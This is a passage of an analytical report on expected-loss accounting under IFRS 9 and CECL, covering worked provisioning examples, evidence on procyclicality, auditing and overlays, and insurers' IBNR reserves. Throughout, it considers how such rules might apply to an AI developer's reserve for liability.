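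A developer worried about one rare accident has no pool to assess, and the accident will most likely never happen. Its reserve would therefore be zero unless the estimate gave weight to unlikely outcomes, as IFRS 9 requires.

### CECL's forecast and what comes after it

Under CECL, on the first day of a loan, a bank records all the losses it expects over the loan's contractual life, allowing for early repayment. It updates the figure at each reporting date. CECL has no stages, so the bank never has to decide whether a loan's risk has increased "significantly".

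FASB does not expect a bank to forecast the economy for the whole of a thirty-year mortgage. The bank starts from its past losses on similar loans and adjusts them for current conditions and for "reasonable and supportable" forecasts. For years beyond those forecasts, it returns to its historical loss rate without adjusting for expected economic conditions. It can't assume zero losses for those years simply because it can't predict them.

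The bank decides how far ahead it can forecast and how quickly to return to its historical loss rate, and both decisions affect the estimate. Suppose its historical losses on five-year loans are 0.4% a year, or 2% over five years. It forecasts a recession that will double the rate to 0.8% in each of the first two years, and it has no useful forecast beyond that. If it returns to 0.4% immediately in the third year, its lifetime estimate is 2.8% of loans, or $2.8 million. If it returns in equal steps and reaches 0.4% in the fifth year, the estimate is 3.2%, or $3.2 million. FASB accepts both methods and concluded that there will rarely be only one acceptable estimate of credit losses.

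Beyond the period it can forecast, a bank can use its historical loss rate to estimate losses, even for the twentieth year of a mortgage. An AI developer would have no such rate to use because it lacks a long record of losses.

### The same loans under each rule

The difference between the rules is easiest to see if the bank ignores discounting and repayments. Its $100 million of loans have a 12-month default probability of 1%, a lifetime default probability of 5% and a loss given default of 40%. On the day the bank makes the loans:

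- The incurred-loss rule records nothing, because nothing has gone wrong.
- IFRS 9 puts the loans in stage 1: $100 million × 1% × 40% = $0.4 million.
- CECL records the lifetime loss: $100 million × 5% × 40% = $2 million.

Soon afterwards the outlook worsens and the lifetime default probability doubles to 10%. The bank judges this a significant increase in risk and moves the loans to stage 2. Both expected-loss rules now give a provision of $100 million × 10% × 40% = $4 million.

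| $ million | Incurred-loss rule | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision on the first day | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Provision after the risk doubles | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| New charge against profit | 0 | 3.6 | 2 |

The provision rises tenfold under IFRS 9 and twofold under CECL, although the loans and the forecast are the same. Of the $3.6 million charge under IFRS 9, only $2 million comes from the worse outlook. The other $1.6 million is loss the bank expected from the start but had not yet recorded. Critics of the stages call this jump a "cliff effect".

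The provision depends heavily on whether the bank judges the increase in default risk to be significant. If the 12-month default probability also doubled, to 2%, but the bank decided the increase was not significant, the loans would stay in stage 1 and the provision would be $0.8 million instead of $4 million.

The jump is smaller when only some loans deteriorate. If the loans in one region deteriorate, and they are a fifth of the total, the bank needs $0.8 million for them under either rule. Adding the provision for the other four-fifths brings the total to $1.12 million under IFRS 9 (2.8 times its original level) and $2.4 million under CECL (1.2 times).

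Small differences in provisions can have large effects on a bank's capital, because banks lend many times what their owners have put in. Hashim and colleagues found that banks in developed countries outside the United States typically had loans in good standing worth more than ten times their equity. If a bank's loans were exactly ten times its equity, the first-day gap of $1.6 million per $100 million of loans would equal 16% of its equity before tax. In 2013 the head of one US bank regulator estimated that CECL would increase American banks' reserves by perhaps 30% to 50%. Studies of the pandemic, when banks had to apply the rules to a sudden economic collapse, give a better idea of the actual effects.

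### Does a day-one charge count the same risk twice?

The two FASB members who voted against CECL, James Kroeker and Lawrence Smith, objected that it counts the same risk twice, once in the interest rate and again in the provision. They argued that a bank has lost nothing on the day it makes a fairly priced loan, because it could sell the loan that day for about what it lent.

Hashim and colleagues put numbers on this, using their portfolio of 1,000 that pays 10% and yields 8% after expected defaults. Discounted at 8%, the payments the lender really expects are worth exactly the 1,000 it paid out. CECL, when a bank applies it by discounting, uses the contractual rate of 10%:

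100/1.10 + 100/1.10² + 100/1.10³ + 100/1.10⁴ + 982.65/1.10⁵ = 927.13

The lender therefore reports a loss of about 73 on the first day. This sum allows for defaults twice, once in the payments and again in the 10% rate, because part of the interest compensates the lender for defaults.

Kroeker and Smith also objected to CECL's effect on growing banks. Each new loan reduces profit on the day the bank makes it, but the interest arrives later. They found this "puzzling and counterintuitive" and thought it might discourage lending to some kinds of borrowers. They supported telling investors about lifetime losses but wanted banks to charge those losses against profit over time, alongside the interest.

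The majority at FASB replied that losses do not arrive evenly alongside interest. They are usually very low just after a bank makes a loan, rise quickly in the early years and then taper off. The majority also doubted that anyone could work out how much of an interest rate pays for default risk, because the rate also depends on competition, collateral and the bank's relationship with the customer. Their main concern was that the balance sheet would mislead investors by showing a larger amount than the bank expects to collect. They added that total losses over the life of a loan are the same under any of the methods, and that profits are similar when lending grows at a stable rate.

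FASB's chairman, Russell Golden, said that CECL "aligns the accounting with the economics of lending", according to the Journal of Accountancy. Kroeker and Smith, who dissented, thought it reflected those economics worse than the old rule did. They are more convincing about value, since the majority did not show in its reply that a bank loses 73 by making a fair loan. The majority's case is stronger on practicality, because the IASB's 2009 proposal avoided the double count but banks could not make it work.

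The IASB largely agreed with the dissenters about lifetime losses, and said it did not require recording them from the start because interest is linked to expected losses. But its 12-month provision also produces a first-day loss of $0.4 million in the example above. Hashim and colleagues defend this as a practical way of spreading losses over time.

For an AI developer, the objection would depend on whether its prices cover the liability it expects. A developer that sells access cheaply to win customers may not be charging for that risk at all, in which case a reserve would not count it twice. FASB's reasoning would still be a problem for the developer, because FASB justified CECL as a way of measuring loans already on a bank's balance sheet, where the provision reduces the value of an asset. CECL also covers commitments to lend, but the bank has already signed those contracts. A developer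 that expects its model to injure strangers has no loan to write down. It would have to record a new liability to people who have not yet been hurt, and CECL did not change the 1975 rule against this.

In November 2025 FASB partly accepted the double-counting complaint. Suppose a bank buys loans with a face value of $100 million from another bank for $98 million, because both banks expect $2 million of losses. Under the 2016 rule, if the loans were healthy, the buyer recorded them at $98 million, then charged another $2 million against profit, leaving them at $96 million. Bloomberg Tax's *US Board Moves to Streamline Purchased Loan Accounting in Update* (2025) reports that the board acted after concerns that banks "double count" losses in this way when they buy or merge with another bank.

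Deloitte's *FASB Amends the Accounting for Purchased Loans* (2025) explains that, under the amended rule, the buyer adds the expected losses to the purchase price. In the example, the buyer starts from $100 million, subtracts a $2 million provision and reports $98 million, with no loss on the first day. FASB had allowed this since 2016 for purchased loans that had already deteriorated, and Kroeker and Smith had asked why healthy loans should get worse treatment. The amendment excludes credit cards. According to EY's *FASB amends ASC 326* (2025), it applies to loans that a buyer obtains more than 90 days after someone else made them, and it becomes compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026. A bank that makes the same $100 million of loans itself must still record the $2 million on the first day.

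## Whether expected-loss provisions made downturns milder or worse, 2017 to 2026

Expected-loss rules help most in a recession if banks record the losses before it starts. A bank that sees trouble two years ahead can add to its provisions while it is still profitable. If it doesn't see the trouble until it arrives, it has to record several years of losses within a few months, when new capital is hardest to find. IFRS 9 had been in force for two years when the pandemic caused the first recession under it. Governments and regulators then gave banks and borrowers so much help that it is hard to isolate the rule's effect.

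### How a worse forecast reduces lending

Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and $9 million of capital, and wants to keep its capital at 9% of its loans. The outlook worsens in a region that accounts for a fifth of the loans, so the bank moves those loans to stage 2. As in the earlier example, its provision under IFRS 9 rises from $0.4 million to $1.12 million. Then:

1. The bank charges the extra $0.72 million against profit, although no borrower has missed a payment.
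2. If it has no other profit to absorb the charge, its capital falls to $8.28 million.
3. That is 9% of $92 million, so a bank that can't raise new capital has to shrink its loans by $8 million.

The cut in lending is eleven times the charge. If many banks make such cuts at once, firms lose credit they cannot replace, more of them default, and provisions rise again. The ESRB warned of this loop in 2017, though it expected that only extreme cases would put banks under pressure to shrink.

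Under the incurred-loss rule, the same bank records no loss when the forecast worsens. It records losses over the next few years, as borrowers default, and until then it can keep lending. But recording losses late can also hurt borrowers, since American banks that did so under the old rule cut their lending more in recessions.

IFRS 9 provisions can change sharply because banks base them on the current forecast and because of the cliff effect when loans move to stage 2. The ESRB's *The cyclical behaviour of the ECL model in IFRS 9* (2019) estimates the cliff effect from EU banks' accounts. If 1% of loans moved to stage 2, the median bank's impairment losses for the year would rise by 11%, and if 5% moved, by 57%.

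Economists use "procyclical" in two senses. In the weaker sense, provisions are procyclical if they rise in bad times, as any accurate measure of loan losses will. In the stronger sense, they are procyclical only if they make the bad times worse. Most of the studies measure whether provisions rise in bad times, not whether they make those times worse, which is what hurts borrowers.

### What the simulations predicted

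For the ESRB's 2017 report, the economists Abad and Suarez modelled a bank that lends to European companies for five years on average. The model's economy switches at random between expansion and contraction. In a contraction, a healthy loan's chance of default within a year rises from 0.54% to 1.91%, and its chance of moving to stage 2 rises from about 6% to 11%. They calculated the bank's provisions and capital under four rules, of which the lifetime rule is the closest to CECL.

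| | Incurred loss | One-year expected loss | Lifetime expected loss | IFRS 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions in expansions (% of average loans) | 0.98 | 1.55 | 4.36 | 2.38 |
| Provisions in contractions (% of average loans) | 1.70 | 2.60 | 5.63 | 3.66 |
| Capital in contractions (% of average loans) | 9.55 | 9.32 | 9.28 | 9.16 |
| Yearly chance of needing new capital in a contraction | 10.3% | 12.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |

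The bank was most likely to run short of capital under IFRS 9. The start of a typical recession used up about a third of its capital conservation buffer, extra capital that banks build up in normal times and may draw on in bad ones. That was about twice the effect under the incurred-loss rule, but the ESRB judged that a bank could absorb it if the buffer was available when the shock hit. In later years the bank did better under IFRS 9, because it had already recorded the losses.

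Under the lifetime rule, provisions swung almost as much as under IFRS 9, yet the bank needed new capital no more often than under the incurred-loss rule. So in this model, recording losses early did not in itself make the bank more fragile. Abad and Suarez assumed that banks lend the same way under every rule, so their results measure pressure on capital but not any effect on borrowers.

The European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test applied IFRS 9 to banks' actual loans. Banks calculated how they would fare in a hypothetical three-year recession designed by supervisors. Although euro-area output fell more in the second year (2.0%) than in the first (0.9%), banks recorded half of their loan losses in the first year. The median bank's losses that year were six times those of the year before. In earlier tests, under the old rule, banks had spread their losses evenly over the three years.

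The ESRB treats that figure as an upper bound, because banks in the test had no warning of the recession and then knew exactly what losses would follow. When the ESRB assumed instead that banks foresaw part of the downturn and moved half of the additional stage 2 loans into that stage a year early, the jump fell from six times to three.

A third simulation favored the new rules more. Buesa, Población García and Tarancón (2019), in *Measuring the procyclicality of impairment accounting regimes*, followed an imaginary portfolio of twenty-year Italian mortgages from 2006 to 2018, using Italy's actual default rates and volumes of new lending. They assumed that under the old rule, a bank would record each loss in equal parts over the six years after a default. Under IFRS 9, the bank recorded losses about a year before default. They consider this a major improvement, but possibly still too late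 to build up reserves before a downturn.

CECL performed best in the main comparison. Banks make more new loans in a boom, so more of CECL's first-day charges fall in good times. But CECL requires a much larger stock of provisions, at 1.5% to 2.5% of healthy loans compared with about 0.25% under IFRS 9.

That result depends heavily on how well banks forecast. Buesa and colleagues ran CECL with three kinds of forecast and measured the correlation of the charge against profit with actual loan losses and with Italy's output in the same quarter. A correlation of 1 means that two series always move together. In the right-hand column, a negative figure means that charges tend to be high when output is low.

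| Rule and forecast | Correlation with loan losses | Correlation with output |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS 9 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| CECL, perfect forecast | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| CECL, one good year, then the long-run average | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| CECL, one good year, then the average of the past five years | 0.52 | −0.34 |

With perfect forecasts, CECL does better than IFRS 9 on both measures. If the bank relies on the past five years instead, CECL ties with IFRS 9 on the first measure and does worse on the second. Real banks' forecasts are closer to those in the last two rows than to perfect foresight, since CECL requires banks to use historical losses beyond the period they can forecast. The simulation assumes the accounting rule doesn't affect how much banks lend.

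Abad and Suarez disagree with Buesa and colleagues about IFRS 9 mostly because they model stage 2 differently. In Abad and Suarez's model, loans can stay in stage 2 for years, and 15% to 18% of the bank's loans are there at any time. In Buesa and colleagues' Italian simulation, loans enter stage 2 only one quarter before they default, so the jump in provisions almost disappears. Buesa and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound for the effect. The EU banks in the stress test fall between the two models, with about 7% of their loans in stage 2 at the end of 2017 and 12% after a year of hypothetical recession.

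### Whether banks can see a recession coming

The optimistic case for IFRS 9 depends on banks foreseeing their losses. The ESRB cites work by Cohen and Edwards, who assumed that banks could predict losses two years ahead. If they could, banks would record more losses and lend less during the boom, and have fewer losses left to record in the recession.

Professional forecasters have a poor record of predicting recessions. The ESRB reports an International Monetary Fund analysis of 1991 to 2016, in which the fund's own forecasts predicted 9 of 212 recessions and private forecasters predicted 2 of 75. Banks have an easier task in one respect, because under IFRS 9 they must judge whether a recession could happen during the life of a loan, but need not say when it will start.

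When banks began to use the rule, they gave bad outcomes little weight. Their central forecast usually determined most of the provision, and at one bank an additional severe scenario accounted for only 7% of expected losses. Some banks assumed house prices would rise even in their stressed scenarios. A bank that forecasts like this has to add most of its provisions after a recession has begun, which is the danger shown in the simulations.

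### Lending after the switch in 2018

The first evidence from real accounts comes from the year banks adopted IFRS 9. Ormazabal, López-Espinosa and Sakasai (2020), in *Switching from Incurred to Expected Loan Loss Provisioning*, studied 293 large banks in 74 countries from 2014 to 2018. In 2018, 189 of them switched to IFRS 9. The other 104, including all the American and Japanese banks, did not switch and served as a comparison group. The study used the price of insurance against government default to identify the countries where credit conditions had worsened most.

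In those countries, the switch raised the growth of banks' loan-loss allowances by 10.6 percentage points more than elsewhere and reduced the growth of their lending by 3.5 percentage points more. Capital ratios barely moved. Ormazabal and colleagues infer that banks lent less to keep the new provisions from lowering those ratios, as in the mechanism above.

The inference is plausible, but the evidence for that last step is mixed. The link between a bank's larger predicted rise in allowances and reduced lending was strong on one measure of lending and statistically insignificant on another. The study also covers only one year under the new rule, without a global recession, and that year's rise in allowances includes the one-off increase from switching to the rule.

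Another study found that banks cut lending, but found no sign that capital was the cause. According to the IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2023), a survey by the board's staff, Ertan compared 80 large banks in 21 countries between 2014 and 2019. In the two years after adopting IFRS 9, banks reduced lending to small and medium-sized firms by an estimated 16% to 20% relative to banks that had not adopted it. They also shortened these loans, charged more interest and asked for more collateral. The cuts were larger at listed banks and at banks where more of the chief executive's pay was variable. Ertan's explanation is that these banks worried about volatile profits, and that small firms are risky and hard to assess.

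If Ertan is right, some of the harm from IFRS 9 falls on small borrowers in ordinary years, and relaxing capital rules in a recession would not remove it. According to the same survey, a similar effect appeared in the United States before CECL began, when banks with subsidiaries that used IFRS 9 raised their loan margins more than purely domestic banks did.

### Why the pandemic was a poor test

Regulators had softened the effect of IFRS 9 on capital before the pandemic began. The European Banking Authority had estimated that the new rule would lower European banks' main capital ratio by an average of 0.59 percentage points on its first day. An EU proposal of May 2017 would let banks add part of this effect back to their regulatory capital for five years. The share was 95% in 2018, followed by 85%, 70%, 50% and 25%, so banks could still add back 70% in 2020.

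Such relief weakens the link between provisions and lending. If regulators let the bank in the first example add back 70% of its $0.72 million charge, its regulatory capital falls by about $0.22 million, and it has to shrink its loans by $2.4 million instead of $8 million. The relief doesn't change the bank's published profit, so investors still get the early warning.

*The impact of IFRS 9 on the cyclicality of loan loss provisions* (Hansen, Charifzadeh and Herberger, 2023) describes more help that banks received in March and April 2020. The IASB said that extending a borrower's payment terms need not count as a significant increase in risk, and that banks should take government support into account in estimating losses. The European Central Bank advised banks to avoid "excessively procyclical assumptions" in their models and allowed them flexibility in classifying loans. The Basel Committee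 then eased the effect of expected losses on capital requirements. Together, these measures held back transfers to stage 2, reduced the losses banks expected, and protected their capital from the losses they recorded.

Hansen and colleagues studied 51 large euro-area banks from 2015 to 2021. The 2,856 observations they report are 357 yearly records with eight variables each. Before the pandemic, from 2015 to 2019, each percentage point of lower growth went with additional provisions of about 0.03% of a bank's assets. After allowing for the pandemic, they found no reliable evidence that IFRS 9 had changed this pattern.

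In 2020 the pattern reversed, and they read this as a sign that the new rule dampened the cycle. The evidence is weak, since a result like this would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of appearing if there were no real effect. It is also limited to differences between countries, because the method removes whatever happened to all the banks in a given year. Banks provisioned less where the economy had shrunk more. Early recognition of losses would not obviously produce that difference, but more generous government support in the countries that suffered most could.

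Pastiranová and Witzany, whose work Hansen and colleagues discuss, reached the opposite conclusion, that provisions under IFRS 9 were procyclical. They used quarterly ratios of impaired loans for 28 EU countries from 2015 to 2020, while Hansen and colleagues used large banks' annual provisions. Neither study measured whether banks lent less because of the rule.

The American evidence has similar problems. In March 2020, soon after CECL began, Congress let large listed banks postpone it, and regulators let those that adopted it anyway delay its estimated effect on their capital for two years. Banks that used CECL in early 2020 had therefore chosen to do so and did not face its full effect on capital, so it is hard to attribute any difference in their lending to the rule.

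A study of 101 listed European banks, included in the IASB survey, found that banks with little capital to spare were more likely to use the transitional arrangements. A simple comparison of banks with and without this relief would therefore compare weaker banks with stronger ones.

### Timing, size and lending

The evidence is strongest on timing. Researchers generally agree that banks recognise losses sooner under IFRS 9, according to the IASB survey. The largest study it covers used 50,175 quarterly observations from 33 countries, 20 of which had adopted the standard. Researchers usually test whether one period's provisions predict the next period's bad loans, and provisions under IFRS 9 predict them better than those under the old rule. Investors also seem to learn from the new figures. Ormazabal and colleagues found that, in countries where credit conditions were worsening, banks with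 a larger first-day increase in allowances had lower share returns around the announcement.

Expected-loss provisions can come sooner than provisions under the old rule and still be late. One researcher in the IASB survey applied the principles of IFRS 9 to Greek government bonds between 2009 and 2011, as the country slid towards default. The resulting provisions came later than the fall in the bonds' market value and were smaller than that fall. Ormazabal and colleagues also describe a safe borrower who unexpectedly defaults on a loan of €450,000. The year before the default, the bank has set aside €1,273 under either IFRS 9 or CECL. The eventual loss is €236,874, about 186 times the provision.

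The simulations and the banks' accounts differ on the size of provisions. Before 2018, surveys predicted that IFRS 9 would raise provisions by 20% to 30%. In the later version of Ormazabal and colleagues' study that the IASB staff reviewed, the average first-day increase was 20% and the median 14%. The increase did not always last. At 61 European banks in another study, allowances at the end of 2018 were 18% lower than a year earlier, partly because the banks held fewer loans and bonds and the economic outlook was good. A rule based on current forecasts should lower allowances when the outlook is good, but as a result banks did not build up a large reserve in good times as Spain's banks had.

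The clearest disagreement is about procyclicality. *Insights From Academic Research on IFRS 9* (Zang, Kabir and Scott, 2026) reviews 35 articles published between 2014 and 2024 and concludes that losses under IFRS 9 are both timelier and less procyclical. The claim about timeliness has broad support. For the claim about procyclicality, the review's introduction cites four studies, which it also uses to support timeliness and usefulness. One is the Greek bond case, another is a laboratory experiment, and a third examines the price of insurance against banks' defaults. None of these three shows what happened to lending in a recession.

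Studies of actual lending, by contrast, suggest that banks lent somewhat less after the switch, especially to small firms and where credit conditions were worsening. These studies cover 2018 and 2019, when there was no general recession. The pandemic brought a severe one, but regulators suspended much of the mechanism by which provisions reduce lending. Their decision suggests that they took the danger seriously, but it also makes it unclear how much lending would have fallen without the relief.

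## How managers and auditors handle uncertain estimates, 2018 to 2026

An auditor can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, but cannot confirm an expected loan loss in the same way because the defaults have not happened yet. Auditors instead judge whether the estimate was reasonable given what the lender could have known on the date of the accounts, so a provision can pass that test and still turn out to be far too small.

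### What an auditor can test

The bank with $100 million of loans estimated a weighted loss of $2.8 million from three economic scenarios. Its auditor can start by checking the data, comparing the balances, interest rates and missed payments in the bank's system with contracts and payment records for a sample of loans. To check the method, the auditor can run the same inputs through separate software and see whether the result is also $2.8 million.

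The assumptions are harder to check. The bank can support a loss given default of 40% with records of what it recovered after earlier defaults, but it has no comparable records for its 30% chance of a recession. If it had weighted the recession and its most likely forecast at 40% each, the estimate would have been $3.1 million, and no record could show which weights were right. The auditor can compare the weights with those of other banks and ask who chose them, whether anyone independent challenged them, and whether they changed when the bank was about to miss a profit target.

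Finally, the auditor can compare the bank's past estimates with what happened. If the bank expected 1% of its loans to default last year and 3% did, it should be able to explain the difference.

Two auditing standards adopted in 2018 cover this work. One is the international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), and the other is AS 2501, which the PCAOB wrote for auditors of listed US companies. Both offer three approaches, which auditors can combine:

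1. The auditor tests how management made the estimate, using checks like those above.
2. The auditor makes an independent estimate and compares the two. If the evidence supports anything from $2.5 million to $3.3 million, the bank's $2.8 million passes. If the bank had recorded $2 million, the auditor would count at least $0.5 million as a misstatement.
3. The auditor looks at what happened between the accounts date and the signing of the audit report, often two or three months later. A settlement in February can show what a lawsuit was worth in December, but two months of repayments say little about losses on five-year loans.

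The range of reasonable estimates can be wide. In the earlier CECL example, two acceptable methods produced $2.8 million and $3.2 million from the same forecast. Auditors often use about 5% of pre-tax profit as a starting point for deciding which errors matter to investors. If the bank earns $1 million before tax, that is $50,000, an eighth of the gap between the two estimates. ISA 540's guidance says that an auditor's range can be several times this threshold. Auditors can catch a careless figure, but they often can't tell which figure within the range is best. For this reason, ISA 540 also tells them to watch for bias, such as a set of estimates that are each reasonable but all flatter the company's profit.

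### Why banks adjust their models' figures

A model is built from data on past loans, so it is least reliable when something new happens. Suppose a bank built its mortgage model on years when interest rates stayed near 2%, and rates then rise to 6%. The model's data include no borrowers whose payments jumped by that much. Managers find $10 million of loans that borrowers will soon have to refinance and judge that their lifetime chance of default has risen from 5% to 10%. For loans already carrying a lifetime provision, they add $10 million × 5% × 40%, or $0.2 million, to the model's figure, an adjustment called an overlay.

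Overlays became common during the pandemic, and banks kept using them for the new risks that followed. In late 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 51 large banks how they provisioned for such risks, including energy shortages, inflation, geopolitical conflict and climate change, and it asked again a year later. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that about a quarter of the provisions on loans in stages 1 and 2 came from overlays, and that the share showed no sign of falling.

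The ECB accepts this because most banks lack the data to model these risks. It considers a well-reasoned overlay better than forcing a new risk into a statistical model with too little data. It considers ignoring the risk worst of all, because the bank then systematically underestimates its losses. An AI developer's whole reserve would be closer to an overlay than to a model's output.

### What supervisors found

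The quality of the overlays varied widely. According to the ECB, a third of the banks lacked a sound process for handling information and relied too heavily on purely subjective judgment. Forty-four percent of the banks did not describe a clear division of tasks and gave their finance and business departments little or no part in the process, so their risk departments made most of the decisions with few checks.

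Some banks accounted for new risks only through their forecast of national output. The ECB objected that a trade war might bankrupt companies that depend on exports without changing national output, so a bank relying only on that forecast would miss the losses.

Many banks also raised the provision for a new risk without checking whether the affected loans belonged in stage 2. In the earlier example of loans whose risk doubled, leaving them in stage 1 cut the provision by four-fifths. Only 49% of banks in the second review let overlays affect staging even partly, up from 43% in the first. The ECB considers that banks contradict IFRS 9 when they treat a risk as large enough for an overlay but ignore it in staging.

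Banks with weaker practices had lower provisions on average. The ECB thinks incentives partly explain this, because loan losses are skewed towards rare, large ones, and a bank that studies its risks more closely usually ends up with a larger provision. The comparison can't prove this, since banks with safer loans may need smaller provisions and also spend less on their methods. The ECB also found that practices improved somewhat after pressure from supervisors, with the share of banks provisioning for climate and environmental risks rising from 16% to 55% in a year.

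In Britain, the auditors of the largest banks report in writing each year to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Saporta (2023), in *Thematic feedback from the 2022/2023 round of written auditor reporting*, describes some of the shortcuts the auditors saw. Some banks lowered the credit score of every company in a sector by one notch. Others scaled up provisions on whole groups of stage 1 loans, using the average coverage of stage 2 loans whose borrowers were still paying on time. These shortcuts increased provisions, but there was little evidence that anyone had checked whether they captured the combined effect of higher inflation and interest rates. Some banks were also still using old models that they themselves rated as underperforming.

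A year later, Bailey (2024) reported in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk* that banks were still using rough calculations and would probably rely on overlays for the foreseeable future. Some banks considered only the mortgages due for refinancing in the next 12 months, while better ones looked about three years ahead. By the following autumn, Bailey (2025) reported in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* that overlays for borrowers facing higher payments had generally shrunk, at some banks because the shock to incomes had already affected much of the loan book.

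Bailey also recommends that banks define the economic conditions in which each model should work. A model built on years of low inflation may fail when inflation is high, and with a stated limit, managers know when to consider an overlay. Some banks had no such limits and no plans to set them.

### Whether managers use the discretion to smooth profits

The SEC suspected SunTrust of building up reserves in good years to smooth its profits, and an overlay gives managers another way to do this. Research is divided on whether IFRS 9 made such smoothing worse, and the IASB staff's survey describes a study on each side.

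Oberson studied about 1,400 quarterly records from 69 banks in 24 countries, covering 2014 to 2018. Banks' loan-loss allowances became more closely linked to their return on assets after the switch to IFRS 9, which Oberson took as a sign of more earnings management. In the later version of their study, Ormazabal and colleagues compared banks that switched with banks that did not, using data through 2019. They found no evidence that banks used allowances to manage earnings or meet capital requirements more than before.

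That comparison helps to remove the effects of changes that affected banks everywhere in the same year. But both studies had very little data from after the switch, and all of it came from before the pandemic, when banks had less reason to make large overlays. As with the American banks that Balla and Rose studied, a link between profits and allowances could also reflect prudence.

Other research tends to support Oberson's finding. Zang and colleagues describe a study by Norouzpour and others that found more earnings management at European banks after the switch, especially in countries with weak regulation. In another study of European banks, Nnadi and colleagues found that a prestigious auditor did not prevent earnings management.

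The ECB has more direct evidence on overlays, because it could separate them from the provisions that models produced. At the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays relative to their loans, but the models' provisions showed no such pattern. If the profitable banks were simply making riskier loans at higher interest rates, the models' provisions should have been higher too. The ECB concluded that overlays are a potential tool for earnings management as well as a best-effort forecast. However, it compared 51 banks on a single date, so it did not observe whether any of them smoothed earnings over several years.

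How managers are paid probably affects how they use their discretion over estimates. In a laboratory experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, which the IASB survey also covers, participants set allowances for unpaid customer bills under different pay schemes. The expected-loss rule increased earnings management less than the researchers had predicted, and not at all when pay depended on profits over the whole economic cycle. Even where earnings management increased, the benefit of more adequate allowances outweighed it. This suggests that giving managers discretion can be worthwhile, although an experiment with simplified decisions is weak evidence of what bank executives would do.

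### What the IASB's review changed

The IASB reviewed its impairment rules between 2022 and 2024, receiving 79 comment letters and holding 48 meetings. *Post-implementation Review IFRS 9 Financial Instruments—Impairment* (2024) concluded that the rules were working as intended and had no "fatal flaws". Almost all respondents agreed that banks now recognized losses sooner, but most responses came from people who write, apply or audit the rules. Only one of the 79 letters came from users of accounts, such as investors, although the board also held seven meetings with them.

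Many respondents complained that practice on overlays varied, including in how companies reused an overlay for a different purpose, and that companies often did not explain in their accounts why an overlay existed or how managers had chosen its size. Some wanted the IASB to issue guidance. The board declined because a list of acceptable methods might rule out other good ones, or companies might treat it as unconditional approval of the listed methods.

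The IASB also refused a request to change the treatment of healthy loans that one bank buys from another, because it thought the change would create an arbitrary distinction between loans a bank buys and loans it makes. FASB went on to change the treatment in the United States in 2025.

The review therefore did not change the method of calculating expected losses. According to the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment*, its main result was a project to improve what companies disclose about credit risk, including overlays, and 13 of the 14 board members supported the project. It was still on the IASB's list of maintenance work in June 2026. A separate project took up questions about loans whose terms change or that a bank writes off. The board was still making tentative decisions on that project in October 2026, according to the IASB's *Amortised cost measurement*.

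Better disclosure would help investors compare banks, but it would not make a poor estimate more accurate. Pressure to improve the estimates comes mainly from bank supervisors. The ECB, for example, can order a bank to adopt a particular provisioning policy.

### What makes bank estimates auditable

Bank estimates are easier to audit than most forecasts, partly because banks make so many similar loans. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans and expects 1% of them to default in a year. If defaults are independent, between 80 and 120 loans will usually default. If the true rate is 2%, about 200 will default, and the auditor will see that the estimate was wrong. With only ten loans, the chance of a year without defaults is 90% if the rate is 1% and 82% if it is 2%, so such a year gives the auditor almost no evidence about which estimate was better.

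Defaults are not independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. A bank that sees 200 defaults may have used the wrong default rate or had an unusually bad year. To tell which, auditors need records that cover several recessions, which usually means decades. Even banks can run short of relevant records. Saporta noted that there had been few recent defaults, so past recoveries might not predict what banks would recover at higher interest rates. Bailey expects gaps in the monitoring of newer models, because losses on recent loans take time to appear.

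Supervisors and auditors can compare banks with one another. The ECB asked all the banks in its review the same questions. An auditor who sees that one bank has provisioned far less than others with similar loans has good reason to ask why. Such comparisons don't reveal a mistake that every bank has made, such as failing to foresee a recession.

Auditors can also compare estimates with later outcomes, provided that banks keep the records and act on them. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2023) found that some banks did not follow up properly when tests showed that their models predicted poorly. Bailey wants banks to test their estimates before and after overlays. If a model predicts 100 defaults and managers raise the figure to 140, the overlay improved the estimate if 130 borrowers default, but made it worse if only 95 do. The result in any one year may be luck, but a bank can repeat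 the comparison every year.

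## Reserves for harm to other people in insurance, asbestos, nuclear power and mining

Liability insurers, nuclear power companies and coal miners, unlike banks, have to set money aside for harm to other people or to land. An AI developer's reserve would be closer to theirs than to a bank's. Accounting rules let companies reserve for harm that has already happened, even if nobody has claimed for it yet. When there is money for future accidents, it is because a law or an insurance contract provides for it.

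### Claims that nobody has reported yet

Insurers hold a reserve called IBNR, for "incurred but not reported", to cover accidents that have happened but that they have not yet heard about. For example, if a builder's scaffold collapses in December and injures a passer-by who does not call a lawyer until March, the builder's insurer already owes money on 31 December for an accident it does not know about. According to Huggins Actuarial's *Understanding IBNR*, actuaries, who calculate these reserves, often use the term more broadly to include growth in claims the insurer already knows about, such as a back injury that turns out to need surgery.

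A common way to estimate IBNR is the chain ladder, one of the basic methods in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Loss Reserving*. It assumes that recent years' claims will grow as older years' claims did. Suppose the builder's insurer has records for three years of accidents, and each year's claims stop growing after two more years. The figures in italics are the insurer's estimates.

| Year of the accidents | Reported by the end of that year ($ million) | One year later | Two years later |
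|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 2024 | 48 | 60 | *72* |
| 2025 | 60 | *75* | *90* |

Reported claims grew by 25% in the first year after the accidents and by 20% in the next, so they grew by half altogether. For the 2025 accidents, the insurer calculates:

$60 million × 1.25 × 1.20 = $90 million

It has heard about $60 million of this, so its IBNR for 2025 is $30 million. It needs another $12 million for 2024.

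If the 2025 claims double instead, they will cost $120 million and the reserve will be $30 million too small. But if a new phone app leads people to report accidents sooner, the $60 million may already include nearly all the claims, and the insurer will reserve too much.

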